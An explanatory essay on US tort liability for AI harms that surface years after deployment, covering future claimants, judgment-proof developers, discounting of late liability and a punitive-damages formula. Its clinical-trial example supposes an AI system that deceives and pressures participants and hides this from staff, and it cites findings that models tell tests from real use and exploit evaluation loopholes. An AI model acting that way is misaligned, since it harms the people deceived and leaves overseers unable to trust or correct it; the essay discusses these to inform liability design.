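# Liability for harms that appear long after an AI system is deployed, and who represents the people harmed

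## Who future claimants are and what liability can do for them

In the United States, a person injured by an AI system will usually have to seek compensation through tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harmed them. Tort law works best when the injury soon follows the act that caused it, because the victim then knows she is hurt, the company that hurt her still exists and its records are intact. Some victims of AI systems will have none of these advantages, because their injuries will appear or be discovered years after deployment. Deployment here means the day a developer puts a system into use or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By the time these victims can sue, the developer may be insolvent, having paid what it had to those who sued earlier.

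Lawyers call such people future claimants. US courts have dealt with them before, in disputes involving workers who had breathed asbestos but were not yet ill and users of the weedkiller Roundup. Some of the law that might help people harmed by AI systems long after deployment comes from those disputes.

### The elements of a tort claim

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, that the failure caused her injury, and that the injury brought losses a court can express in money, called damages.

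*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, which matters for future claimants because many of them will never have opened an account with the developer or agreed to its terms.

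A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. To decide whether it did, a court looks at earlier decisions, expert opinion and industry custom. Breaching a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence and sometimes conclusive, but complying with regulations does not usually clear the developer. The test is what a careful developer would have done at the time, so a jury in 2034 judging conduct from 2026 would have to work out what good practice was eight years earlier.

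Causation is often the hardest element to prove in AI cases. The plaintiff has to connect what the developer did, what the model did and her injury, and a court may hold that another person's unforeseeable misuse of the model broke the chain of causation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, and the company answered that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* quotes John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology, who doubts that such suits will remake the industry as the tobacco settlements did, partly because it is so hard to prove that a technology caused one person's injury. He was speaking of deaths that followed soon after the chatbot conversations.

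Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that developing a frontier model might conceivably join the list, but courts rarely extend it, and they typically refuse to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's control. A developer no longer controls a model's weights after publishing them. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for its article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

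Product liability is a separate body of rules for defective products, stricter than negligence in some states and close to it in others. Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits rely on it heavily, alleging defective design and failure to warn. Whether a chatbot is a "product" remains disputed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open when the parties settled.

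In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models but proposes a malfunction doctrine that would make fault easier to prove. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly falls below legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help a person who sues ten years later, with no access to what the developer's engineers knew, more than it would help most plaintiffs, though she would still have to prove causation.

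A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If the defendant behaved outrageously, the court may add punitive damages to punish the conduct and discourage its repetition.

### Where US law stands

Dozens of suits blaming AI systems for deaths and injuries are pending in US courts, and Congress has passed no general statute on AI liability. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on the subject. It is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, and many courts follow its summaries of the law.

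The number of suits has grown quickly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product-liability suits against AI companies in early November 2025. Edelson (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, relays a Guardian report that 30 more were filed in a single day in September 2026 on behalf of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight states have since sued OpenAI as well, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. The "hundreds of lawsuits" that the Knight-Georgetown Institute mentions in presenting its litigation tracker involve technology companies in general and include antitrust and copyright disputes, so that figure isn't comparable with these counts.

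In August 2026, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with non-consensual intimate images, as the main federal law specific to AI. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design, among other things, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* discusses it as a proposal. For now, liability rules come from the states, mostly from their judges, and vary by state.

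The American Law Institute's Council approved the project *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. According to the project page, it aims to derive principles for assigning responsibility from existing common-law doctrine. The institute's better-known Restatements summarise settled case law, but Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting with Ramakrishnan, said at the launch that there was not yet enough case law on AI to restate. Advisers and members were due to discuss a draft in June 2026, according to an institute meeting notice. The project's participants include judges, academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

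The project covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. This limit could exclude a large share of the injuries in current lawsuits, many of which are psychological. Some state law has a similar limit. In December 2025, a federal court dismissed claims of addiction to an online gambling service because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq.

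### Four groups of future claimants

A future claimant is a person who has no injury, or does not know of one, on the date when a claim is priced, settled or barred. For example, if a company settles its lawsuits in March, someone who feels well at the time is a future claimant for the purposes of that settlement, even if she falls ill in April and could then have sued.

Future claimants are either exposed or unexposed. Exposed claimants have already had contact with the AI system that will harm them. Some know they have used it, while others have encountered it without knowing, through a product or service that contains it. Unexposed claimants have had no contact with it yet, and they include people who are not yet born.

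Each of the four invented cases below illustrates one of these situations, and the later sections test every legal device against all four. In each case, the developer settles every claim against it three years after deployment, before the injury has appeared.

| Case | Invented facts | The victim on the day of the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot case | A child uses a companion chatbot at 13 and at 21 develops a psychiatric illness linked to it. Account records exist. | Exposed and aware of it |
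| Code case | A model writes faulty code for a medical device. Eight years later the fault injures a patient who has never heard of the model. | Exposed and unaware |
| Open-weights case | A developer publishes a model's weights. Six years later a stranger uses a modified copy in an attack. | Not yet exposed |
| Fertility case | A model makes an error in designing a fertility drug. The error injures a child whose parents conceive after the drug has been sold. | Not yet born |

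The code case assumes that the patient already relies on the device when the developer settles. A patient who receives the device a year later would not yet be exposed at the time of the settlement, although the fault and the eventual injury are the same.

A court might want to warn these four people that a settlement is about to affect their rights. It could email the chatbot user, or her parents, using the account records, but a healthy 16-year-old has little reason to read a legal notice about an illness she does not have. It might reach the patient through the hospital, but she could not tell that a letter about a language model concerned her unless the device maker had recorded which model wrote its code. The court could not list the attack's victims, because the attacker has not chosen them yet. In the fertility case there is nobody to notify, and the future parents may not have met.

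### Why AI harms can appear late

Harm from an AI system can be delayed for several unrelated reasons, rather than by a single latent hazard like an asbestos fibre in the lung. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Of these harms, slow psychological injury most resembles one already in litigation. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two suits by adults who say that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial, and the delay they describe is a matter of months. Many of the complaints concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired in February 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire, so those suits have already outlasted the system. Nobody could yet have observed an illness that surfaces eight years after childhood use, because ChatGPT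 has been public only since late 2022. The lack of such cases therefore doesn't show whether they will come, and the link between childhood chatbot use and later illness is an assumption.

Of the four cases, the code case is the best supported, because it requires only that a common kind of error remain in a long-lived machine, not a new kind of injury. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, have begun to write code and assist with research, as Ramakrishnan observes, and their output goes into products that carry other companies' names. Flaws in ordinary software can go unnoticed for a long time. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's claim of April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is a company's account of its own product, but if it is even roughly right,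 some of the most widely used software in the world contained serious faults that its makers had missed. There is no obvious reason that code written by a model would be free of such faults.

Flaws in the models themselves can also go unnoticed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before deployment. It describes evidence about AI risks in general as slow to emerge and hard to assess, with harm documented for some risks and uncertainty about others.

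Published weights create another kind of delay, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. One user may strip out a model's safeguards in the first year after its release, and a criminal may find that version five years later. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks, according to Bengio and colleagues, but an attack using such an old copy is still a prediction. Its victims might never learn that AI was involved, as in van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a person whose bank login a thief steals with a model's help.

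Courts have begun, however, to receive claims from people who never used the system they blame. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* notes wrongful-death suits in which a chatbot allegedly induced a user to harm someone else, and the Tumbler Ridge suits follow that pattern. The victims there were strangers to OpenAI, much as the victims in the open-weights case would be strangers to the developer. But the Tumbler Ridge victims were hurt in the same year as their lawsuits, and their lawyers could describe how the attacker used the product.

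### Deterrence, compensation and representation

Writers on AI liability often speak of holding developers accountable. This covers three aims, and a rule can serve one while neglecting the others. Deterrence gives the developer a reason to be careful. Compensation gives the injured person money for the injury. Representation gives her someone to speak for her before a settlement or court order determines her rights.

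Suppose a regulator expects a new model to injure 100 people over ten years, at a cost of $1 million each, and $10 million of extra testing would halve the number of injuries. A statute requires the developer to pay the expected cost of the injuries to the Treasury on the day of deployment. The developer would owe $100 million without the tests but only $50 million with them, so it spends the $10 million on testing. This prevents fifty injuries, but fifty people are still hurt. The statute gives them no claim to the money, which the government has already spent, and no one questioned the $1 million figure on their behalf.

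This is a deterrence-only design, a liability rule judged only by how much care it induces, regardless of who receives the money. It is still worth considering, because the fifty people who stay healthy are better off than any award could make them, though no one will ever know who they are. For the victims in the open-weights case, whom no court could find in advance, prevention may be the most valuable thing liability can offer.

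Late victims can be compensated only if there is still money to pay them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court cannot extract more from a company than its resources allow. The order of payment is a second limit, because large awards to the first plaintiffs, including punitive damages, may push the whole industry to take more care but also use up the money later plaintiffs would need. This worry has some basis in the case of Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy.

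Representation matters because the great majority of viable tort claims end in a settlement, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and the terms of a settlement depend on who negotiates it. People who are already ill want to be paid now and in full, while people who may fall ill later need part of the money kept in reserve, perhaps for decades. The same lawyer cannot easily argue for both groups, and only the people who are already ill are able to hire one.

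## Deterrence: liability as a price on expected harm

A deterrence-only design need not compensate late victims or give them a representative, so the case for it depends entirely on how much harm it prevents. Economists treat liability as a price. A company that must pay for the injuries it causes will spend money on preventing them until further prevention costs more than it saves. Delay can weaken this incentive, because a developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model today may give little weight to damages it might owe in fifteen years.

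### How liability induces care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes a company that may cause an accident and can make one less likely by taking care. Let x be the cost of the care it takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society bears the cost of the care as well as the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

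x + p(x)h

where p(x)h is the expected harm. Each extra dollar of care usually reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it. Spending should therefore rise until one more dollar would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar, and stop there.

In the earlier example, a model will injure 100 people, at a cost of $1 million each, unless its developer spends $10 million on tests that halve the number. A second round of tests, also costing $10 million, might prevent only five more injuries. The total cost to society would then be $100 million without tests, $60 million with one round ($10 million for the tests and $50 million of remaining harm), and $65 million with two. One round has the lowest total cost, even though 50 people are still injured.

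The developer instead adds the cost of care to its own expected liability. Under strict liability, if it always pays in full, its expected liability equals the expected harm, so it faces the same three totals as society and chooses one round of tests. Weil (2024) bases his case for liability on this logic in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Developers of frontier models impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability makes them pay.

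The developer also has to decide whether to deploy the model at all. Suppose it expects to earn $55 million from a model whose total cost to society is $60 million. Under strict liability, it bears the whole cost and will not deploy. Under negligence, a developer that has run the required tests owes nothing for the fifty injuries that remain, so it deploys. It spends $10 million and earns $55 million, and the victims bear the other $50 million.

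In these calculations, the developer's totals are the same whether it pays the injured people, the Treasury or a charity, as long as the money doesn't return to the developer. Shavell leaves victims out of his analysis because, in his model, nothing they do affects the chance of an accident. If victims could protect themselves, the recipient would matter, since people who expect full compensation may be less careful. This concern hardly applies to the patient in the code case and cannot apply to a child who has not been conceived.

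Outside the model, who receives the award affects deterrence because someone has to bring the claim. In tort law that is usually the victim, who sues because she will keep the award. If the award went to the Treasury, an official would have to look for the injuries and prove what caused them. If the official found fewer injuries than the victims would have, the developer would expect to pay less and would take less care.

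### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay a court award in full. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 as if it would make him liable for $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

Suppose he could take a precaution costing $2,000 that would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. It would reduce expected harm by $5,000, so society would be better off if he took it. But it would reduce his own expected loss by only $1,500, so under strict liability he wouldn't take it.

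Negligence does better here. If courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it frees him from liability. He then compares the $2,000 cost with an expected loss of $3,000 (a 10% chance of losing $30,000) and takes the precaution. With assets of only $15,000, however, he would ignore it under either rule. Negligence's advantage also depends on courts being able to tell, years later, who took reasonable care. Weil adds that negligence pushes developers only towards well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones.

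Limited assets also distort the choice of precautions. A developer with $20 billion in assets gains nothing by reducing a possible harm from $40 billion to $25 billion, because either would ruin it, but it still gains by making the harm less likely. It might therefore pay for tests that reduce the chance of a disaster while neglecting emergency plans that would contain one.

Economists have disagreed about whether poor companies always take too little care. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that they may not, because safety costs a company less if it would otherwise lose the money to its victims in bankruptcy. Shavell had avoided this issue by treating care as effort that does not use up the company's assets. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, answer that a company run for its shareholders would pay out spare money as dividends to keep it from victims.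 Every dollar spent on safety would then reduce the dividend by a dollar. The dispute matters little for rare disasters because, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Beard's effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely.

### What fifteen years do to the price

For a late injury, the limit on assets is only one of several reasons why the developer expects to pay less than the harm. The developer may have disappeared by then, or the victim may be unable to prove her claim or may have missed the deadline for bringing it. Even a payment that is certain to fall due costs less today if it is due in fifteen years. Put together, expected liability is

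min(h, A) × s × q ÷ (1 + r)^t

where min(h, A) is the harm or the developer's remaining assets, whichever is smaller, s is the chance that the developer survives, q is the chance that a claim succeeds, r is the developer's discount rate and t is the number of years until payment. The probability of the accident multiplies both the harm and the liability, so it makes no difference to the ratio between them.

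Suppose a harm of $40 billion occurs in year 15. The developer has a 50% chance of still existing then, and if it does, it will have $20 billion in assets. A claim against it would have a 40% chance of succeeding.

| Step | Developer's expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $40 billion | 100% |
| Limit of $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | 50% |
| Survival, 0.5 | $10 billion | 25% |
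| Success of the claim, 0.4 | $4 billion | 10% |
| Liability discounted at 10% a year, harm at 2% | $0.96 billion, against harm of $29.7 billion | About 3% |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm stops spending on care once an extra dollar prevents less than $10 of harm. At the final figure, it stops once an extra dollar prevents less than about $31 of harm.

Ample assets do not solve this problem. A large developer could pay for the 100 injuries at $1 million each. But if the same probabilities of survival and success apply, the first round of tests reduces its expected liability by $10 million instead of $50 million, which only equals the cost of the tests. If the developer discounts future liability at all, the tests cost more than they save it.

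Earlier economists often treated insolvency and the failure to catch a defendant as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat them separately in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for late injuries because each problem needs its own remedy. Better records would raise the chance that a claim succeeds, and a reserve fund would provide money to pay it if the defendant has none left.

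Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that they are independent, which is optimistic. A flaw that injures people in year 15 may well have injured others in year 5, so the developer is most likely to have run out of money when the late harm is large. Its true share would then be lower than 10%.

### When discounting is a distortion

Discounting does not weaken deterrence when the developer and society use the same rate. If safe investments earn 2% a year, a developer can cover a $4 billion payment in year 15 by setting aside about $3 billion now. If society also discounts the harm at 2%, the developer's share stays at 10%. Van ’t Veld and colleagues use the same rate for the firm and society in their model, so discounting does not distort how much care the firm takes there.

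The distortion comes from the gap between the company's discount rate and society's. A company that wants a 10% return treats a dollar owed in year 15 as 24 cents today, while society, at 2%, values a dollar of harm in that year at 74 cents. The company will prefer to spend its money on growth, even where spending it on safety would do more good. Managers who expect to leave long before year 15 may discount the liability even more steeply.

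The size of the gap depends on what the 10% rate includes. Investors in young companies may demand high returns partly because so many of them fail. If the rate already accounts for failure, multiplying by a survival probability of 0.5 counts that risk twice, and removing that factor would raise the developer's share to about 6%. The 2% rate for harm is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks an injury in 2041 matters as much as the same injury today would not discount the harm, which would lower the share to 2.4%.

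Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap by charging the developer premiums from the start. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such insurance tends to reduce a company's care when insurers cannot observe it.

### Companies that choose to be judgment-proof

In the worked example, the developer's assets are fixed. Real companies have some control over how much a successful claimant could collect from them, and a long delay gives them time to use that control.

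Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. They argue that large awards give a company a strong reason to avoid paying, and that the delay gives it many ways to do so, such as handing the dangerous stage of production to a separate, smaller company. To test whether this was happening, they ran a regression (a statistical method that tries to separate the effects of several factors) on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

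The entry of small firms is indirect evidence of evasion, because a new firm in a dangerous trade may have no connection with a larger one that wants to escape liability. Counting entrants also does not show how many injured workers went unpaid. The study is still more relevant than most research on judgment-proof companies, because it concerns claims that combine long delays with large awards, as late AI claims may.

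*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes one such arrangement. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished pesticide back to it. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

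The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills in US waters. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite press reports that some shipping companies responded by preparing to divide their fleets into companies owning one ship each. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability for it, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the act, so these figures don't show how much of the rise the new liability caused.

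Liability may still deter harm. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995, while the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less severe, but only after they corrected for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. Other economists might make that correction differently. They also found signs that firms were moving risky processes into smaller companies, which are partly sheltered from liability. The two findings are compatible, because liability can make exposed firms more careful while moving some of the danger to firms that are less exposed.

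An AI developer could try something similar by licensing its model to thinly funded companies that run companion chatbots. A victim might still sue the developer for the model's design, but she would have to prove that the harm came from the model and not from what the smaller company had done with it.

### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked whether the leading developers would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion. He based that sum on roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not on an estimate of the harm AI might do.

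Using financial figures from around mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Among the startups, Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million, Cohere about $100 million and Anthropic about $2 billion. Trout thought $20 billion of liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic unless its investors rescued it. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 but lost about $5 billion, and its survival would also have depended on raising more capital. He considered xAI safer than its revenue suggested, because it had expensive computing hardware and Elon Musk's backing.

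The startups were growing so fast that figures like these date quickly. Trout notes that OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, more than three times its 2024 revenue, and that investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. If that growth continued, OpenAI could more easily survive a $20 billion award, although projections reported in 2024 implied that it might lose as much as $14 billion in 2026.

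Such growth is reassuring mainly for people who will be harmed soon. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and the disaster that leads to a damages award might also destroy those expectations. Trout considers that OpenAI's backers might sell their shares instead of investing more, and he expects the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Nobody can tell from a startup's present revenue whether it will exist in 2041. Character.AI, a smaller developer, is already in bankruptcy.

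Trout once argued that limited assets are the main reason developers take too little care, but he later came to doubt it. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. This is an appeal to intuition, but he supports it by pointing to the industry's race for market share, in which research on rare disasters brings no reliable advantage. If he is right, even a developer that can pay every claim will be less careful than the model predicts.

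Competition improves safety where customers notice defects, so liability has less to add there. But competition puts little pressure on developers to prevent injuries that appear late. The user in the chatbot case may have stopped using the product years before she falls ill, and the victims in the other three cases were never the developer's customers.

Some safety work would remain underfunded even if liability equaled the expected harm. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that a developer that pays for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) cannot easily keep the results to itself. Its competitors share the benefit, so it has a reason to do too little of the research, however much liability it expects.

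### Is deterrence enough on its own?

The argument that deterrence is enough assumes that developers last long enough to face late claims, that courts usually find the cause of an injury, that injured people have other insurance and so do not depend on the developer's money, and that preventing an injury is worth more than compensating someone for it. If all four assumptions hold, the best liability rule is the one that prevents the most harm, whoever receives the money.

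Among writers on AI, Weil comes close to this position. He rejects the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a template for AI. The Act caps nuclear operators' liability and requires them to insure up to the cap, which he thinks makes sense only if liability is mainly a way to compensate victims. But he still wants victims to be paid, and under his own proposals plaintiffs keep their awards.

**Firms last.** The wealth of the largest developers supports this premise, and the research on small firms in dangerous trades counts against it. But liability can deter even a firm that later fails. As Weil points out, the expectation of liability shapes a developer's conduct, and what matters is what the developer expects on the day of deployment. A founder who is certain that her company will still exist in 2041 will take full account of late claims, even if the company fails in 2031. Her confidence may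 have prevented some injuries, but the people who are hurt anyway will have no one to sue for compensation. It could also lead her to underestimate the chance that her model will hurt anyone.

**Courts must find the cause.** Weil compares AI with climate change, where a tax works better than liability because emissions are easy to measure and the harm is almost impossible to trace to one emitter. He expects AI harms to be easier to trace and the risk of each decision harder to measure, which favours liability. Delay weakens this argument because it makes harms harder to trace. In the code case, someone would have to establish which model wrote a few lines of software eight years earlier. In the open-weights case, a court might decide that the attacker's conduct broke the chain of causation, and Weil accepts that liability cannot cover harms whose causal chains are too long. A court could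 in theory correct for missed claims with punitive damages. If only 40% of valid claims succeed, awards of two and a half times the loss would restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm, provided it could pay them. Successful claimants would then receive more than they had lost, and the other 60% would still receive nothing.

**Victims have other insurance.** Shavell writes that, in principle, well-informed people would insure themselves against being hurt by someone who cannot pay, as many drivers do against uninsured motorists. Health insurance often pays for treatment whatever the cause of the illness, so the premise is more plausible for medical bills than for lost earnings. Lost earnings may be the larger loss for someone who develops a psychiatric illness at 21 and has hardly worked. Shavell also recognises that people may not insure against risks they do not understand, as with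 the patient who has never heard of the model in her medical device. The child in the fertility case could not have bought a policy before being conceived. Shavell's remedies include requiring potential victims to insure themselves and setting up a publicly financed insurance fund. Both would give late victims another source of money, but someone other than the developer would pay for the harm. He also considers requiring potential injurers to hold a minimum of insurance or assets, and making third parties with ample assets liable for the harm injurers cause. Those measures would keep the cost on the injurer's side, but relying on them means giving up the premise that victims are already insured.

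**Preventing harm is better than compensating people for it.** This is the strongest of the four premises. Staying well is better than any award, and prevention protects people without anyone having to identify them. It therefore helps future claimants who have not yet been exposed as much as those who have.

The premise still does not justify ignoring the people who are hurt anyway. Preventing the last few injuries would usually cost more than the injuries themselves, so some remain even when the developer takes the right amount of care. In the example above, one round of tests was the best choice, and it left fifty people injured. Since the developer's incentive is the same whoever receives its $50 million, paying those fifty people does not weaken deterrence, though it adds the expense of finding them and keeping the money safe until they appear. Deterrence and compensation conflict only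 when the developer has too little money to pay both its early and its late victims.

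## Making a developer pay before the harm occurs

Some harms would be uninsurable, meaning that the damages would exceed the developer's assets and any insurance it could buy. If a model helped to kill a million people, even the richest developer would be judgment-proof.

One response is to make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller injury whose damages the developer can afford. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts do this through punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the harm it risked as well as the harm it caused. Weil has kept to the idea since, and Harvard College (2026) listed it with strict liability and compulsory insurance in the notice for a talk he was due to give that February.

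### How the charge works

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it lies to some, pressures others and hides this from the staff. The participants fall ill and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but it could not have known that the deception would be limited to a clinical trial. A system with larger goals might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage.

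The jury would award compensatory damages as usual. It would then estimate the uninsurable harm that the developer had risked and divide that sum among the plaintiffs. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff's share, S, as

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, which is the sum of each possible catastrophe's probability times its size. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve her expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

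In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. EP equals EA because every participant suffered the same kind of injury. Each plaintiff accounts for 1% of the compensable harm, so she receives 1% of N, or $20 million, in addition to the $100,000 for her own harm.

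The last part of the formula matters when the injuries differ. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants and gave the other 50 a wrong dose by mistake. Work to prevent deception would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, while better dosing checks would do little to reduce it.

| | 50 deceived participants | 50 participants given a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| EP | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| EP ÷ EA (the average is 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
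| Punitive damages each | $36 million | $4 million |
| Punitive damages for the group | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

The developer would save little by fixing only the dosing errors. N would hardly change, so the 50 deceived participants would share nearly the whole $2 billion. Weil designed the formula to have this effect, but he acknowledges that a developer could avoid punitive damages entirely by preventing every compensable injury, without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

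N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators test a model for particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of following it and the chance that a capable model would do so, then multiply the two. Ten percent times 2% would give the 0.2% in his example. Adding the results for all the tested routes gives a lower bound, since evaluators may overlook other routes.

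The estimate must also reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed on the day of deployment. In his article, Weil says an injury may help evaluators decide which routes to examine but should not change the probabilities they assign to those routes. He is a little less strict in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, because the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known.

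Wrongful-death law could undermine this calculation. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover what the life was worth to the person who died. A sudden and painless human extinction would leave no relatives, so a court that applied this rule literally could set the damages for it at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he would still like legislatures to include the value of the life itself in damages, which US regulators put at roughly $10 million.

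### When the warning was not certain to come

Weil defines CT as the compensable harm the conduct was expected to cause. He then suggests that juries could measure the harm the system actually did, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after the first failure. The two measures give different results unless the smaller injury was certain.

Suppose the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million, although the actual harm was $10 million. If the formula uses the expected figure, each plaintiff receives $200 million and all of them together receive $20 billion. A developer facing a 10% chance of paying $20 billion expects to pay $2 billion, which matches the risk it created. If the formula uses the actual figure, the total award is $2 billion and the developer expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

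Full deterrence therefore requires much larger awards than the ones in Weil's example, and the developer has to be able to pay them. Trout estimates that $20 billion of liability could have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025. Under Weil's plan, a developer can therefore still be judgment-proof, but the problem arises at the warning instead of at the catastrophe.

### Who receives the money

In Weil's example, a plaintiff who lost $100,000 receives $20.1 million. The jury bases nearly all of that award on harm that other people might suffer in a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens ten years later, its victims receive nothing from the award, and the developer has less money left to pay them.

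Weil does not regard this as a serious defect, because he sees compensation in suits against companies as a welcome by-product of deterrence. He told AXRP that perhaps not all of the punitive damages should go to the plaintiff, and his 2024 paper discusses a statute that would divert part of them into an AI safety fund. Such a fund might prevent some injuries, but it would not compensate anyone for the injuries it failed to prevent.

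Economists have a general answer to the windfall. Polinsky and Che (1991) point out in *Decoupling Liability* that a defendant need not pay the same amount the plaintiff receives. Raising the payment and lowering the award can preserve deterrence while reducing the number of lawsuits and their cost, as long as the award is still large enough for someone to bring the case. If each trial participant kept $1 million, she would still receive ten times her loss, and $1.91 billion would be left over.

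Polinsky and Che's argument does not depend on what happens to the money left over after the plaintiff is paid. Sharkey would use it to compensate other victims. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), she argues that part of what courts call punitive damages is compensation for harm the defendant did to people outside the lawsuit. Courts could award "societal damages" for that harm and pay them into a fund for those people.

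Several states already take a share of punitive awards. Georgia takes 75% in product liability cases for its treasury, and Indiana takes 75% for a fund that helps victims of violent crime. Neither state reserves the money for people the same product injures later. Courts have occasionally redirected an award without a statute. In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross* (2002), Ohio's Supreme Court cut a punitive award against a health insurer from $49 million to $30 million. The court let the dead patient's husband keep $10 million and sent the rest, after lawyers' fees, to cancer research.

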